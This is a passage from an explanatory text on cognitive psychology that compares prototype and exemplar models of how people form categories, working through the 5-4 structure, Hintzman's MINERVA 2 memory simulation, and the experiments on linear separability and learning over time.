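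The exemplar model also gives 1111, an unstudied card, a high probability of being placed in A. Four of the five cards in A differ from it in one feature, and no card in B is that close. Its probability is about 0.86, slightly higher than that of 1010, which the person has studied. If the similarity number is 0.1, as it might be when memory is fresh, the studied card has the higher probability, 0.97 against 0.95. If forgetting raises the number to 0.4, the new card has the higher probability, 0.81 against 0.78. Medin and Schaffer used this property to explain why people's accuracy falls faster on the cards they studied than on a prototype they never saw. Earlier researchers had taken this difference as evidence that people store the prototype separately.

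### Why storing examples is not enough

If similarity is just the number of matching features, the exemplar model makes the same prediction as the prototype model, even though it stores every card.

On that measure, 1110 matches the five members of A on 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2 features, an average of 2.6. A's true average is 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 on the four features. Comparing 1110 directly with it gives matches of 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, which also add up to 2.6. For 1010, both methods give 2.4. Both cards average 1.75 with the members of B, so 1110 is again the better member of A, even though every card is in memory. For this reason, Medin and Schaffer group models that use average distance to the stored examples with prototype models. In both, each feature contributes to the result independently of the others.

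Multiplying similarities makes close matches count for more than middling ones. Suppose one category has a member that differs from the new item in one feature and another that differs in three, while a second category has two members that each differ in two. Both categories average two mismatches, but if each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the summed similarities are 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327 for the first category and 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 for the second. The first category has the higher sum for any multiplier between 0 and 1.

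Medin and Schaffer also give an intuitive argument for multiplying similarities rather than adding them. A mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but nobody concludes that it is one. Adding up the points of resemblance would give the mannequin a fairly high score, whereas multiplying gives it a score close to zero because its value for being alive is close to zero. A feature can therefore be practically necessary for membership without anyone having stored a definition.

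### Categories with the same average

A prototype model cannot distinguish two categories that have the same average. Suppose category A contains small white counters and large black ones, and category B contains small black counters and large white ones. If we code small and white as 0, and large and black as 1, A is {00, 11} and B is {01, 10}. Both categories have the average (0.5, 0.5), so every counter is equally far from both averages. The model therefore gives a probability of 0.50 for every counter, whatever the attention weights.

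Summed similarity separates A from B. The counter 00 has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to 11, so its summed similarity to A is 1.09. It has one mismatch with each member of B, so its summed similarity to B is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The probability of a correct answer is therefore 1.09 / 1.69, or about 0.65, and by symmetry it is the same for the other three counters. With a similarity number of 0.1, the probability rises to about 0.83. In general, if the similarity number is s, a counter's summed similarity is 1 + s² to its own category and 2s to the other. The difference is (1 − s)², which is positive unless s is 1 and the person cannot tell the counters apart.

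The counter categories are not linearly separable. Two categories are linearly separable if we can give each feature a weight so that the weighted sum of an item's features is above some cut-off for every member of A and below it for every member of B. The 5-4 structure, however, is linearly separable. If we ignore the second feature and count the 1s in the other three, every member of A has at least two and every member of B has at most one.

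No choice of weights works for the counters. If the weights are u and v, then 00 scores 0, 11 scores u + v, 10 scores u and 01 scores v. The two scores in A add up to u + v, and so do the two in B. But if both members of A scored above the cut-off and both members of B scored below it, A's total would be larger.

The same argument applies whenever each category contains a pair of items that are opposite in every feature. Smith and Minda built such categories from six-letter nonsense words. Each category had a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that differed from the other category's prototype by one letter. The exception was the exact opposite of one of those five words, so a person who weighted one letter heavily enough to classify the exception correctly would misclassify its opposite.

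A prototype model with one prototype per category and the same distance formula for both can sort items with yes-or-no features perfectly only if the categories are linearly separable. Even then, success isn't guaranteed. With equal attention to all features, the model is at chance on cards 1010, 1100 and 0110 of the 5-4 structure. If the second feature gets no weight and the others get equal weight, the model classifies each of the nine cards correctly with a probability of at least 0.83. A fair test must therefore let the model adjust its attention weights.

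Critics could object that a collection like the counters is too artificial to be a proper category. Medin and Schaffer took this objection seriously because their first experiment used categories that were not linearly separable. They replied that nobody had shown natural categories to be linearly separable, and they designed the 5-4 structure partly so that their case would not depend on whether natural categories are.

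Storing instances also makes a difference within a single category. Suppose the two children whose dogs had the same averages see a new animal with none of the four properties. Its summed similarity to the dogs the first child remembers is about 0.11. For the second child, who remembers one dog with none of the properties, it is about 1.02.

### Between one average and every instance

A learner could also store several averages for one category. Someone who knows both lapdogs and sheepdogs might keep one summary for each and compare a new animal with both. The varying-abstraction model, which Vanpaemel and colleagues applied to the 5-4 structure, covers every such possibility. It divides each category into groups, averages the members of each group, and treats the averages as exemplars. It is the same as the prototype model when each category is a single group, and the same as the exemplar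 model when every instance is its own group. There are 52 ways to divide five items into groups and 15 ways to divide four, so the 5-4 structure allows 52 × 15 = 780 models.

Suppose a learner divides A into {1110, 1010, 1011} and {1101, 0111}, and B into {1100, 0110} and {0001, 0000}, and stores the average of each group. The learner then stores four averages instead of nine cards. With the same similarity number, 1110 gets a probability of about 0.55 and 1010 about 0.77. These are lower than the exemplar model's figures, but the order is the same. So if people find 1010 easier than 1110, that is evidence against a single average per category, but it does not show that they remember every card.

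The varying-abstraction model does not explain why a learner would form some groups rather than others. Other models build clusters as examples arrive. SUSTAIN starts simple and adds a cluster when an example doesn't match what its existing clusters predict, so a learner with one cluster for mammals might add another on meeting a bat.

Statistical models can instead use a rule that gives every new item some chance of starting a cluster. If n items have already arrived, the new one joins an existing cluster of m items with probability m / (n + α) and starts its own with probability α / (n + α). The model then adjusts these probabilities according to how well the item fits each cluster. If the only items so far are four dogs in one cluster, a fifth dog joins them with probability 0.8 when α is 1 and 0.2 when α is 16, before any adjustment. Values of α near zero move the model towards a single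 prototype, and very large values move it towards separate exemplars.

Griffiths, Canini and colleagues (2007) show in *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process* that a more general version of this scheme includes the existing "rational" models of categorization as special cases. Rational models derive a way of categorizing from what a good statistical learner would do. In the general version, categories can also share clusters, so a learner could use what it knows about one category to learn another.

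This kind of flexibility may help a learner sort things correctly, whether or not people learn this way. *Abstraction and Generalization* compares four models that adjust how much they average, including SUSTAIN and the varying-abstraction model, with the two extremes, the prototype and exemplar models, on three artificial and three natural sets of categories. The varying-abstraction model did well on categories that called for different amounts of averaging. The exemplar model also did well once the researchers adapted its sensitivity. Lowering the sensitivity lets more stored instances influence each decision, which has some of the same effect as averaging them.

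### Categories as probability distributions

Statisticians have a similar choice when they use a sample to estimate how common different values are in a population. They can assume the values follow a bell curve and use the sample to find its centre and width, or they can place a small bump over each observation and add the bumps together, without assuming an overall shape.

*Categorization as probability density estimation* (1995) applies this distinction to concepts. On this reading, a person estimates how densely each category's members are packed around the new item, and favours the category with the higher density. A prototype model places one curve over the category's average, while an exemplar model places one over each stored instance, with the sensitivity c determining how narrow these curves are. The exemplar curves are bell curves only if the model squares the distance, because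 an exponential of the unsquared distance has a sharper peak.

For example, suppose someone has met four dogs that were 20, 30, 60 and 70 centimetres tall. A single bell curve fitted to these heights peaks at 45 centimetres, where there were no dogs. Four narrow bumps, one centred on each dog's height, add up to a curve with one hump for the small dogs, another for the large ones and a dip between them. Galton warned of the same problem with composites of a mixed group.

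The statistical reading also explains when each method works better. If the members of a category cluster around one centre, a single curve estimates the category better from a few examples, because the separate bumps reflect accidents of which members the person happened to meet. If the members form two clusters, one bell curve will never fit, however many examples the person sees, but the sum of the bumps will approach the true distribution, provided that the bumps become narrower as examples accumulate. This property, which statisticians call consistency, ensures that a learner who estimates the categories from feedback eventually makes roughly the same decisions as one who knew the true distributions.

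Because the exemplar model adds similarities instead of averaging them, its predictions also depend on how many examples each category has. In the 5-4 structure, it predicts that a person who could not tell the cards apart at all would answer "A" with probability 5/9, because five of the nine cards were in A. The prototype model predicts a probability of 1/2.

### What a test of the two models can settle

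For many categories, the two models make nearly the same predictions. Medin and Schaffer cite the psychologist Stephen Reed, who had noted that almost every model predicts that people will classify a prototype well, and that experimenters must take special measures to tell the models apart. Even in the 5-4 structure, which Medin and Schaffer designed to distinguish the two models, both strongly predict that people will put 1111 in category A.

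When the models disagree and the prototype model fails, the person may have stored every instance, several averages or another kind of summary. Some models of the 1970s assumed that people count how often features occur together. For a card with four features, the learner would update four counts for single features, six for pairs, four for triples and one for the whole card. Counting pairs is enough to sort the black and white counters, although the counts describe the category rather than any particular counter. Medin and Schaffer acknowledged that such models made most of the same predictions as their context model, which they preferred mainly because it was easier to work with.

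The result of a comparison also depends on which models are included. The exemplar and prototype models are only two of the 780 models for the 5-4 structure. *Abstraction and model evaluation in category learning* (2010) reports that when only these two are compared, most of the thirty data sets favor the exemplar model, which assumes no abstraction, but that evidence for partial abstraction can appear when the models in between are included. Adding models creates another problem. Lee and Vanpaemel (2007) point out that researchers usually treat all the candidates as equally probable before seeing any data, even when they have reasons not to. With 780 equally probable models, the exemplar and prototype models together have a prior probability of about a quarter of one per cent.

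Asking how much a person averages, over which instances and how sharply, is therefore more useful than asking which of the two models is true. The answer could differ between "dog" and "furniture", or change as someone learns. The formulas predict only which category a person will choose, so even a good answer would not show whether the averaging happens at encoding or, as in Hintzman's model MINERVA 2, at retrieval.

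## How can stored episodes yield an abstraction that was never stored?

Someone who hears the word "dog" can picture a typical dog, even if no dog they have met looks quite like it. If memory contains only particular dogs, it is not obvious where the picture comes from. The simplest answer is that people work out an average as they learn and store that average. Experiments with dot patterns in the late 1960s seemed to show that they do.

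### The dot-pattern experiments

Michael Posner and Steven Keele published the first of these experiments in 1968. To make a category, the experimenter places nine dots at random to form a prototype, then moves the dots short distances in random directions to produce a distortion. The category consists of many such distortions. The patterns are meaningless, so participants have no earlier experience of the category. They learn to sort distortions of several prototypes without seeing the prototypes or being told that they exist.

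In a typical version, which Hintzman takes from work by Donald Homa and colleagues in 1973, participants learn three categories with three, six and nine examples respectively. Once they can classify all eighteen examples correctly, they take a test that mixes these with the prototypes, new distortions and unrelated random patterns. Other participants wait up to several weeks before taking the test.

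On an immediate test, people often classify the studied patterns best, but they also do well on the prototypes. After a long delay, their accuracy on the studied patterns falls to about the level of the prototypes or below it. New patterns are easier to classify when they are closer to the prototype and when their category had more examples.

People forget studied patterns faster than the average of those patterns, which looked like proof that the average is stored separately. Even after a delay, people also do somewhat better on studied patterns than on equally distorted new ones, so many researchers concluded that people store both an average and the examples.

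Posner and Keele wrote in the abstract of their 1968 paper, which Psychology Software Tools reprints, that it was unclear whether people abstract the prototype while learning or only when they first see it in the test. The lasting advantage of studied patterns is also weaker evidence for stored examples than it seems. Hintzman points out that the average of the patterns someone has studied is usually closer to those patterns than to others from the same category, so a person who stored only the average would show the same advantage. But people put random patterns into the largest category most often, which counts against a stored average because the largest category should have the most accurate average and so be the easiest to rule out.

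### How MINERVA 2 retrieves a blend

Hintzman built MINERVA 2, a computer simulation, to see how much of this he could explain if memory held only traces of single experiences. Each trace is a list of features, each with the value +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means the trace has no information about that feature. Some features describe the pattern and others its name. Learning copies each feature into the trace with a fixed probability, and forgetting resets features to 0 at random.

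A cue is another list of the same kind, with 0 for everything it leaves open. The simulation first compares the cue with every trace. If P(j) is feature j of the cue and T(i,j) is feature j of trace i, the similarity of trace i to the cue is

S(i) = (P(1)T(i,1) + P(2)T(i,2) + …) / n

Here n is the number of features that have a value other than 0 in the cue, the trace or both. Similarity is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for an exact opposite. The next step turns similarity into activation:

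A(i) = S(i)³

Cubing keeps weak matches from swamping a strong one. If activation were equal to similarity, four traces with a similarity of 0.2 would together count as much as one with a similarity of 0.8. After cubing, it would take 64 of them. The exponent therefore controls how strongly retrieval favors close matches, as sensitivity does in the exemplar model. Because the exponent is odd, negative similarities also stay negative.

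Finally, the simulation multiplies each trace's features by its activation and adds up the results, feature by feature:

C(j) = A(1)T(1,j) + A(2)T(2,j) + …

Hintzman calls this sum the echo. It is a blend of all the traces, formed at retrieval, much as Semon had proposed. The traces' total activation also measures how familiar the cue is, but the simulations of category learning don't use this measure.

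Suppose each trace has two name features and five pattern features. The prototype is +1 on all five pattern features. Memory holds three distortions of it under the same name, each with a different pattern feature reversed.

| | Name | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | +1, +1 | −1, +1, +1, +1, +1 |
| Trace 2 | +1, +1 | +1, −1, +1, +1, +1 |
| Trace 3 | +1, +1 | +1, +1, −1, +1, +1 |

If the cue is the name alone, it matches two of the seven features of each trace, so every trace has a similarity of 2/7 and an activation of 8/343, or about 0.023. For the first pattern feature, the echo is 0.023 × (−1 + 1 + 1), and for the fourth it is 0.023 × (1 + 1 + 1). The echo's five pattern features are in the proportions 1, 1, 1, 3, 3. All five are positive, as in the prototype, although no trace has all five positive. The features on which the examples disagreed are weaker in the echo, a difference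 that the prototype lacks.

Now suppose the cue is the pattern in trace 1, without the name. Its similarity to trace 1 is 5/7, but its similarity to each of the others is only 1/7, so trace 1 is activated 125 times as strongly as each of them. The retrieved pattern has the proportions −123, 125, 125, 127, 127, almost exactly those of the studied pattern. The same three traces can therefore produce either an abstraction or a particular memory, depending on the cue.

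### What the simulations reproduced

Hintzman applied the same method to traces with ten name features and thirteen pattern features. He generated three random prototypes and stored three examples of one, six of another and nine of the third, each with four of its pattern features reversed. When he used a category's name as the cue, the echo's average correlation with the unseen prototype was .62 for three examples, .73 for six and .79 for nine. In one run with nine examples, the echo was closer to the prototype than any stored example was, because it had the wrong sign on only one feature while every example differed from the prototype on four.

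He then erased each stored feature with a probability of 0.75. The simulation lost more accuracy on the studied patterns than on the prototypes, as people do, even though every trace decayed at the same rate.

Hintzman attributes this result to redundancy. A studied pattern has one excellent match in memory, while a prototype has several moderate ones, which are unlikely to all disappear together. The three traces above show the effect in an extreme form. Before any forgetting, the first studied pattern calls up the name with a strength of 127/343, and the unseen prototype with a strength of 81/343. If trace 1 vanishes, the studied pattern's strength falls to 2/343, but the prototype's falls only to 54/343. Studied patterns and prototypes can therefore be forgotten at different rates even if memory holds only one kind of record.

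The simulation also classified new patterns better when they were closer to the prototype and when the category had more examples. It put 22, 31 and 34 per cent of random patterns into the categories with three, six and nine examples, because a larger category is more likely to contain a trace that happens to resemble a random pattern. In larger categories, people's accuracy depends less on how close a test pattern is to a studied example. MINERVA 2 also reproduced this result, which researchers had taken as further evidence of abstraction.

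The simulation forgot faster than people do, although storing six traces of each example instead of one reduced the gap. Hintzman wanted to reproduce only the direction of each effect, not the exact numbers, so these successes are weaker evidence than a close quantitative fit would be.

MINERVA 2 also appeared to conflict with one well-known result. Posner and Keele had reported that people classified highly distorted new patterns better after learning more varied examples, whereas the simulation did better after less varied ones. Hintzman replied that the original participants had practised until they reached a set level of accuracy, so those with more varied examples needed many more trials and would have stored more traces. When he stored ten copies of each moderately distorted example, the simulation did better in nine of twelve comparisons than with one copy of each mildly distorted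 example. In data that Homa and a colleague published in 1984, with the number of trials held equal, people did better after less varied examples, as the simulation had.

### Using the echo as a new cue

A blended pattern may give a good idea of what dogs look like, but a blended name is useless. When Hintzman used the prototypes as cues, the names in the echo correlated with the correct names at an average of only .58, .83 and .88 for the three category sizes.

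He solved this by rescaling the echo and using it as a new cue. The first echo contains a rough version of a name, so traces with a similar name become more active in the next round. After three or four rounds, the echo usually contains a nearly perfect copy of one of the stored names, though sometimes it is the wrong name.

An abstraction can survive when the process is repeated. If the pattern with the proportions 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 goes back into memory with its name, the next echo has the same proportions. Small differences between the three traces' activations shrink each round with an exponent of 3, but with an exponent of 5 they would grow until the echo was close to one of the studied patterns. The sharpness of retrieval can therefore determine whether the echo from the same memories settles into a general pattern or a particular one.

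Hintzman also used repeated echoes to answer a challenge from Renée Elio and John R. Anderson. In 1981 they had asked people to classify descriptions of the members of two fictional clubs. In one condition, a new description with features A and B shared one feature with each of two studied descriptions, AC and DB, which had nothing in common with each other. In the other, the new description EF and the studied descriptions EG and EH all shared feature E. The new description was equally similar to the studied ones in both conditions, yet people did better in the second. Elio and Anderson concluded that people must have stored a generalisation, such as "members with E belong to this club".

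In a simplified version of the task, MINERVA 2 was correct on the first echo 70.9 per cent of the time when the examples shared features and 68.2 per cent when they didn't, which was not a reliable difference. By the third echo, accuracy was 72.1 per cent and 57.0 per cent. When the echo is used as the next cue, similar traces reinforce each other, because each trace's new activation depends on its similarity to the whole echo. The simulation shows that the result doesn't require a stored generalisation. But the difference grew mainly because the model got worse when the examples didn't share features, so it is less clear why people would benefit from repeating the process in that condition.

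### When does it matter that traces are separate?

In 1982 the psychologist Janet Metcalfe Eich argued that combining experiences at retrieval has the same effect as combining them at encoding. Whether this is true depends on how activation relates to similarity.

Suppose first that activation is equal to similarity, without cubing, and that n is the same for every trace and cue. For each pair of features, j and k, the learner can multiply their values within each trace and add up the products:

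M(j,k) = T(1,j)T(1,k) + T(2,j)T(2,k) + …

Putting the formula for similarity into the formula for the echo, and rearranging, gives

C(k) = (P(1)M(1,k) + P(2)M(2,k) + …) / n

The learner can add each new experience to the table of totals, M, and discard the trace without changing the echo that any cue produces. Under these conditions Eich was right, and no test of what people retrieve could show whether they had kept the traces. The condition on n matters because n varies in Hintzman's version when traces have missing features. Reichle, Veldre and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Neural Implementation of MINERVA 2* that modellers can instead divide by the total number of features, which is fixed.

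With cubing, totals for pairs of features are not enough to work out the echo. In the earlier example of the counters, small white and large black ones belong to category A, and small black and large white ones to category B. Six features represent small, large, white, black, "A" and "B", each with the value 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. A cue of "small" and "white" matches the small white counter on two features, the small black and large white ones on one each, and the large black one on none. Without cubing, the names "A" and "B" both have a strength of 2 in the echo, so it doesn't favor either category. With cubing, "A" has a strength of 2³ = 8 and "B" a strength of 1³ + 1³ = 2. A learner who counted pairs of features separately for each category could also sort the counters, but because the category name is itself a feature, that means counting combinations of three.

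Cubing still doesn't make separate storage necessary. It multiplies the features of each trace three at a time, and the echo multiplies each result by a fourth feature. With a fixed divisor, a table of totals for every combination of four features would therefore be enough. Kelly, Mewhort and West proved in *The memory tesseract* that MINERVA 2 is equivalent to a composite memory of this kind. For Hintzman's 23 features, the table would have 23⁴ = 279,841 entries, many of them duplicates, whereas his eighteen traces contain 414 numbers. But the table doesn't grow with experience, so it would take up less room than the traces once there were more than 12,167 traces. According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (2021), researchers have compressed the table into a few long vectors, though this loses some accuracy.

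These composites differ in how much they preserve. Galton's plate records a separate total for each point. The table M also records which pairs of features occurred together, so it would differ between the two children whose dogs had the same averages. The larger table records combinations of four features.

Separate traces also let the learner choose the sharpness at retrieval. Hintzman suggests that people might use an exponent of 1 to generalise broadly and 5 to make fine distinctions. A learner that stored only the totals needed for an exponent of 3 wouldn't have enough information to use an exponent of 5. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning* notes that replacing the power with an exponential gives the retrieval rule used in some modern neural networks.

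The simulations in that 2023 paper raise similarity to the power of 100, so a trace with similarity 0.9 has more than 100,000 times the influence of one with similarity 0.8.

### Models that blend at encoding

Several psychologists in the 1980s proposed that memory is a composite. Knapp and Anderson (1983), in *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage*, used a table of totals like M to link patterns with names. They described each example as the prototype plus a deviation. As examples accumulate, the prototype's contribution grows while random deviations tend to cancel out, so the table eventually behaves as if the learner had seen the prototype repeatedly. With few examples, the deviations still matter, and the model favours the patterns it has stored.

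Their model can do more than average positions because of the way it codes the dots. Each dot produces a bump of activity that spreads over many units and fades with distance. Suppose the same dot appears in four examples, at equal distances to the left of, right of, above and below its place in the prototype. If that distance is less than about 0.69 times the length over which activity fades, the four bumps merge and their total activity is higher at the prototype's location than at any of the four studied ones. If the distance is twice the fading length, the examples are too far apart for the prototype to emerge, because the total is about 0.54 at the prototype's location and 1.14 at each of the others.

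Knapp and Anderson tested the model by teaching people three categories with one, six and twenty-four examples. Each category appeared 24 times in training, so people saw the single example 24 times, and they later classified it without error. In categories with more examples, they did worse on the studied patterns and better on new patterns and the prototype, as the model predicts. They put 5.9, 31.1 and 63.0 per cent of random patterns into the one-, six- and twenty-four-example categories respectively. The number of traces cannot explain this preference because each category had the same number of trials, so the variety of the examples probably does.

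The experiment does not show that people store a composite. Knapp and Anderson acknowledge that a model that stores separate traces and uses the same measure of similarity would make the same predictions, and that even a pure prototype model could explain their main results.

McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, stored memories as changes to the connections in a small neural network. Their learning rule changes each connection in proportion to the network's error, rather than by the same amount for every experience. The error is the difference between the input a unit receives from outside and the input it receives from the other units, so a pattern the network can already predict changes the connections very little.

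In one simulation, a boy sees fifty dogs, each once and each with a different name. The network learned the typical dog but did not link it to any name. In another, the boy repeatedly met a neighbour's dog, Rover, and his grandmother's dog, Fido, and also met a series of unfamiliar dogs that his father called "dog". When given the name "Rover" or "Fido", the network produced the right individual, and when given "dog", it produced the prototype, even though Rover differed from the prototype in only one of sixteen visual features. So blending at encoding need not erase individuals, at least those the learner meets often.

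This network has the same difficulty with the counters as the table of pairs, because it can predict each feature only from a weighted sum of the others. To solve this, McClelland and Rumelhart propose coding features in combination, for example with a unit for "small and white". They admit that the choice of combinations is rather arbitrary, and Hintzman objects that there is no principled way to limit it. With 23 features there are more than eight million possible combinations.

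MINERVA 2 also depends on suitable coding. If one feature codes size as +1 for small and −1 for large, and others code colour and category in the same way, a small white cue activates the small white trace and the large black trace equally but with opposite signs. Both traces belong to category A, so their contributions to the category name cancel out, even after cubing.

McClelland and Rumelhart's main objection to separate traces is that they seem to require unlimited storage and a way to search it. MINERVA 2 avoids a search by comparing the cue with every trace at once, but it must still store them all. Reichle and colleagues show how a simple network could implement this kind of memory by assigning a new unit, or group of units, to each experience and storing the trace's features in its connections. They argue that the brain may have enough spare neurons, but their network shows only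 that such a memory is possible.

Forgetting seemed to favour MINERVA 2 over CHARM, Eich's composite model. CHARM combines two lists of features by convolution, which multiplies every element of one by every element of the other and adds the products in a fixed pattern. The model then adds the result to a single trace, where memories are "blended" or superimposed, in a phrase quoted by Loterre's *Composite Holographic Associative Recall Model*. Hintzman reports that CHARM reproduced the effects of typicality and category size, but not the slower forgetting of prototypes. It also needed a separate store of known items to identify its noisy output. Composite storage in general need not have these problems, since a large enough composite can reproduce MINERVA 2 exactly.

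### What Hintzman leaves unexplained

MINERVA 2 allows for stored abstractions. If someone hears "dog", pictures a typical one and thinks about it, Hintzman expects that experience to leave a trace like any other. He doubts that such traces contribute much to sorting, because seeing a dog would mostly activate memories of seeing dogs rather than of trying to define them.

The simulation needs features before it can store its first trace, and Hintzman assumes the basic ones are unlearned. Some are sensory, such as colours and smells, but others are abstract relations, including "before", "same as", "greater than" and "has as parts". Semon seems to have tried to use sensory features alone. Hintzman calls his own assumption a concession to rationalist philosophy, and thinks it necessary if everything people learn consists of traces of particular episodes. MINERVA 2 therefore explains how people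 can form new general ideas from old ones, but not where the first general ideas come from.

A list of features also has no structure, so a list containing "dog", "man" and "bites" does not record who bit whom. Hintzman's earlier model, MINERVA 1, stored structured descriptions, but it classified each new item by its nearest match and could not produce an abstraction. He acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that abstraction at retrieval could work with structured information.

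## Do people sort things by an average or by remembered examples?

Medin and Schaffer tested the 5-4 structure on 32 volunteers. Each person saw nine cards one at a time, guessed whether each belonged to category A or B, and then heard the answer. Training stopped when the person sorted all nine cards correctly in one round, or after 16 rounds. Only 19 people got all nine right.

The exemplar model predicts that card 1010 will be easier to learn than card 1110, and the prototype model predicts that it won't be. On average, people made 3.3 errors on 1010 and 4.9 on 1110. This difference was statistically reliable and favours the exemplar model. In a test after training, people also rated their confidence. On a scale from 1 (confidently wrong) to 6 (confidently right), 1010 scored 5.4 and 1110 scored 4.8, but this difference was not reliable.

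The test also included 1111, the unstudied prototype of category A. It scored 5.3, and none of the 32 people recognised it as new. This is weak evidence for a stored prototype, because people called 87 per cent of all the new cards old, and 1111 did not differ reliably from the others.

Medin and Schaffer's first experiment used six cards: 1111, 1010 and 0101 in category A, and 0000, 1011 and 0100 in category B. The new test cards came in three matched pairs. In one pair, 0111 is as close to A's most common features as 1000 is to B's, so a prototype model predicts that the two are equally easy to classify. But 0111 is one feature away from two members of A and from no member of B, while 1000 is one feature away from one member of each category. People did better on 0111 than on 1000, as the exemplar model predicts, and the other two pairs showed the same pattern.

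This held right after training, a week later, and when the experimenter laid the six training cards on the table. The experiment shows that people compare a new card with particular examples when they can. But people who could see the cards didn't need to remember them, so the same pattern of answers can arise without help from memory.

### Categories that a weighted sum cannot separate

If people sort by averages, they should find linearly separable categories easier to learn than other categories. In *Linear separability in classification learning*, Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) ran four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability matters much.

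A fair comparison has to match the separable and inseparable categories in other ways. Their fourth experiment used items with three yes-or-no features. In the separable version, category A was {110, 101, 011} and B was {001, 010, 100}, so an item belonged to A if it had at least two 1s. An inseparable version with the same design has {100, 110, 011} as A and {010, 001, 101} as B. In both versions, two members of the same category share one feature on average, and members of opposite categories share 1.33.

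Both versions have six pairs of items that differ in a single feature. In the separable version, every pair has one item in each category, while in the inseparable version, two of the pairs fall within a single category. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the exemplar model predicts an average accuracy of about 0.65 for the separable version and 0.71 for the inseparable one, whereas a prototype model predicts higher accuracy for the separable version.

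Medin and Schwanenflugel found no reliable difference, and later researchers often cited this as evidence against prototypes. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, explain why this evidence was weak. Each group had only 16 people, and only 11 of the 32 mastered the task. The inseparable group got 65 per cent of its answers right, which is about what a person would score by looking at only one feature. The items were photographs of faces that varied in hair colour, hair length and smile, and no photograph appeared twice. Such photographs are closer to ordinary life than coloured shapes, but people tend to see a face as a whole, while the models assume that they take in each feature separately.

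Levering and colleagues repeated the experiment with 270 students, using squares and triangles, and trained them for longer. The students found the inseparable categories easier, getting 80.6 per cent of training trials right, compared with 74.5 per cent for the separable ones. In a final test without feedback, the figures were 92.3 and 83.8 per cent. Levering and colleagues calculate that the original experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of this size.

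A model with one average per category cannot explain this result, even with modern refinements. The exemplar model can explain it, but so can SUSTAIN, which forms clusters, and a neural network that learns to reconstruct the members of each category. One group of students also found the exceptional items especially easy. With equal attention to all features, the exemplar model predicts that they will be the hardest. In the example above, 011 has a predicted accuracy of about 0.62, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 for the other two members of its category.

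All these categories had only three members. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) repeated earlier studies but used larger categories that were easier to tell apart, and prototypes and linear separability both seemed to matter more. When J. David Smith and his colleagues fitted each person's answers separately, the prototype model did better for about half the people. Fitting the group's average answers had hidden this, because averaging puts the prototype model at a disadvantage.

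### Averages first, examples later

Smith and Minda suspected that earlier experiments had also compared the models too late. Researchers usually trained people until they had mastered a few items before making the comparison. By then, people had seen each item so often that they could hardly avoid remembering it.

So Smith and Minda followed people throughout training. Students sorted fourteen nonsense words, such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", into two categories of seven. In the inseparable version, each category included one exception that looked like a member of the other. Smith and Minda divided the training into blocks of 56 trials and fitted both models to each student's answers in each block. For each word, they squared the difference between the predicted and actual proportion of "A" answers, then added up the squares, so a lower total means a better fit.

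The table gives the average misfit in the first and last three blocks of the three experiments that used large, inseparable categories. The fourth experiment replaced the words with drawings of bugs.

| Experiment | Early: prototype | Early: exemplar | Late: prototype | Late: exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: words, 392 trials | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 2: words, 560 trials | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
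| 4: bugs, 560 trials | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The prototype model's early advantage was reliable in all three, but the exemplar model's late advantage was reliable only in the second, partly because people changed at different times. The early differences look small, but chance limits how well any model can fit only four answers per word in each block. When Smith and Minda simulated people who always used a prototype, the prototype model's advantage was about the same size, 0.07.

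The students' mistakes show the change more clearly. For more than 200 trials of the second experiment, they put the exceptions in the wrong category about as consistently as they put ordinary words in the right one, even though the computer corrected them each time. They also became very good at the prototypes. The standard exemplar model cannot produce both results. It underestimates accuracy on the prototypes by an average of 19 per cent when its settings make the exceptions hard enough, and overestimates accuracy on the exceptions by an average of 44 per cent when its settings make the prototypes easy enough. After about 300 trials, the students had learned enough of the exceptions that no version of the prototype model could match their results.

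The students in Smith and Minda's first experiment don't seem to have been just following a simple rule about one or two letters. Smith and Minda fitted every such rule, and even the best ones did much worse than the prototype model.

The third experiment gave a different result with small categories, each made of four four-letter words with a weak prototype. The prototype model never fit better than the exemplar model, and by the end its misfit for the inseparable categories was 0.73, against 0.13 for the exemplar model. Smith and Minda concluded that the 5-4 structure and others like it had made exemplar models look more general than they are. With so few items, people may just learn a name for each one without noticing that the items form categories.

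People therefore seem more likely to rely on averages early in learning, when a category has many members that cluster around a centre. They rely more on particular examples when a category has few of them, when they see each one many times, or when the categories overlap. Smith and Minda's experiments don't show which of these conditions matters most, because the small categories differed from the large ones in all of them. For instance, students saw each word 70 times in the small categories and 40 times in the large ones. The early advantage for prototypes also did not appear for the separable categories in the second experiment.

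What people do late in learning is also unclear. In the exemplar model, every stored word influences every decision. Smith and Minda tried a simpler mixture, in which a person sometimes compares the word with a prototype, sometimes guesses, and sometimes remembers the answer for that exact word. This mixture had no more adjustable numbers than the exemplar model, and it fitted the answers well throughout training. The exemplar model may therefore have done well late in training only because people had memorised the list.

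### Examples with more decisive answers

Nosofsky and his colleagues replied that these results reflected how people turn evidence into answers, and how flexible the competing models were, more than what people had stored. In the standard choice rule, a person whose evidence favours A by three to one answers "A" 75 per cent of the time. But someone with the same evidence might answer "A" almost every time. An exponent, γ, can represent this:

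P(A) = S(A)^γ / (S(A)^γ + S(B)^γ)

When γ is 1, this is the standard rule without bias. As γ increases, the person chooses the favoured category more consistently.

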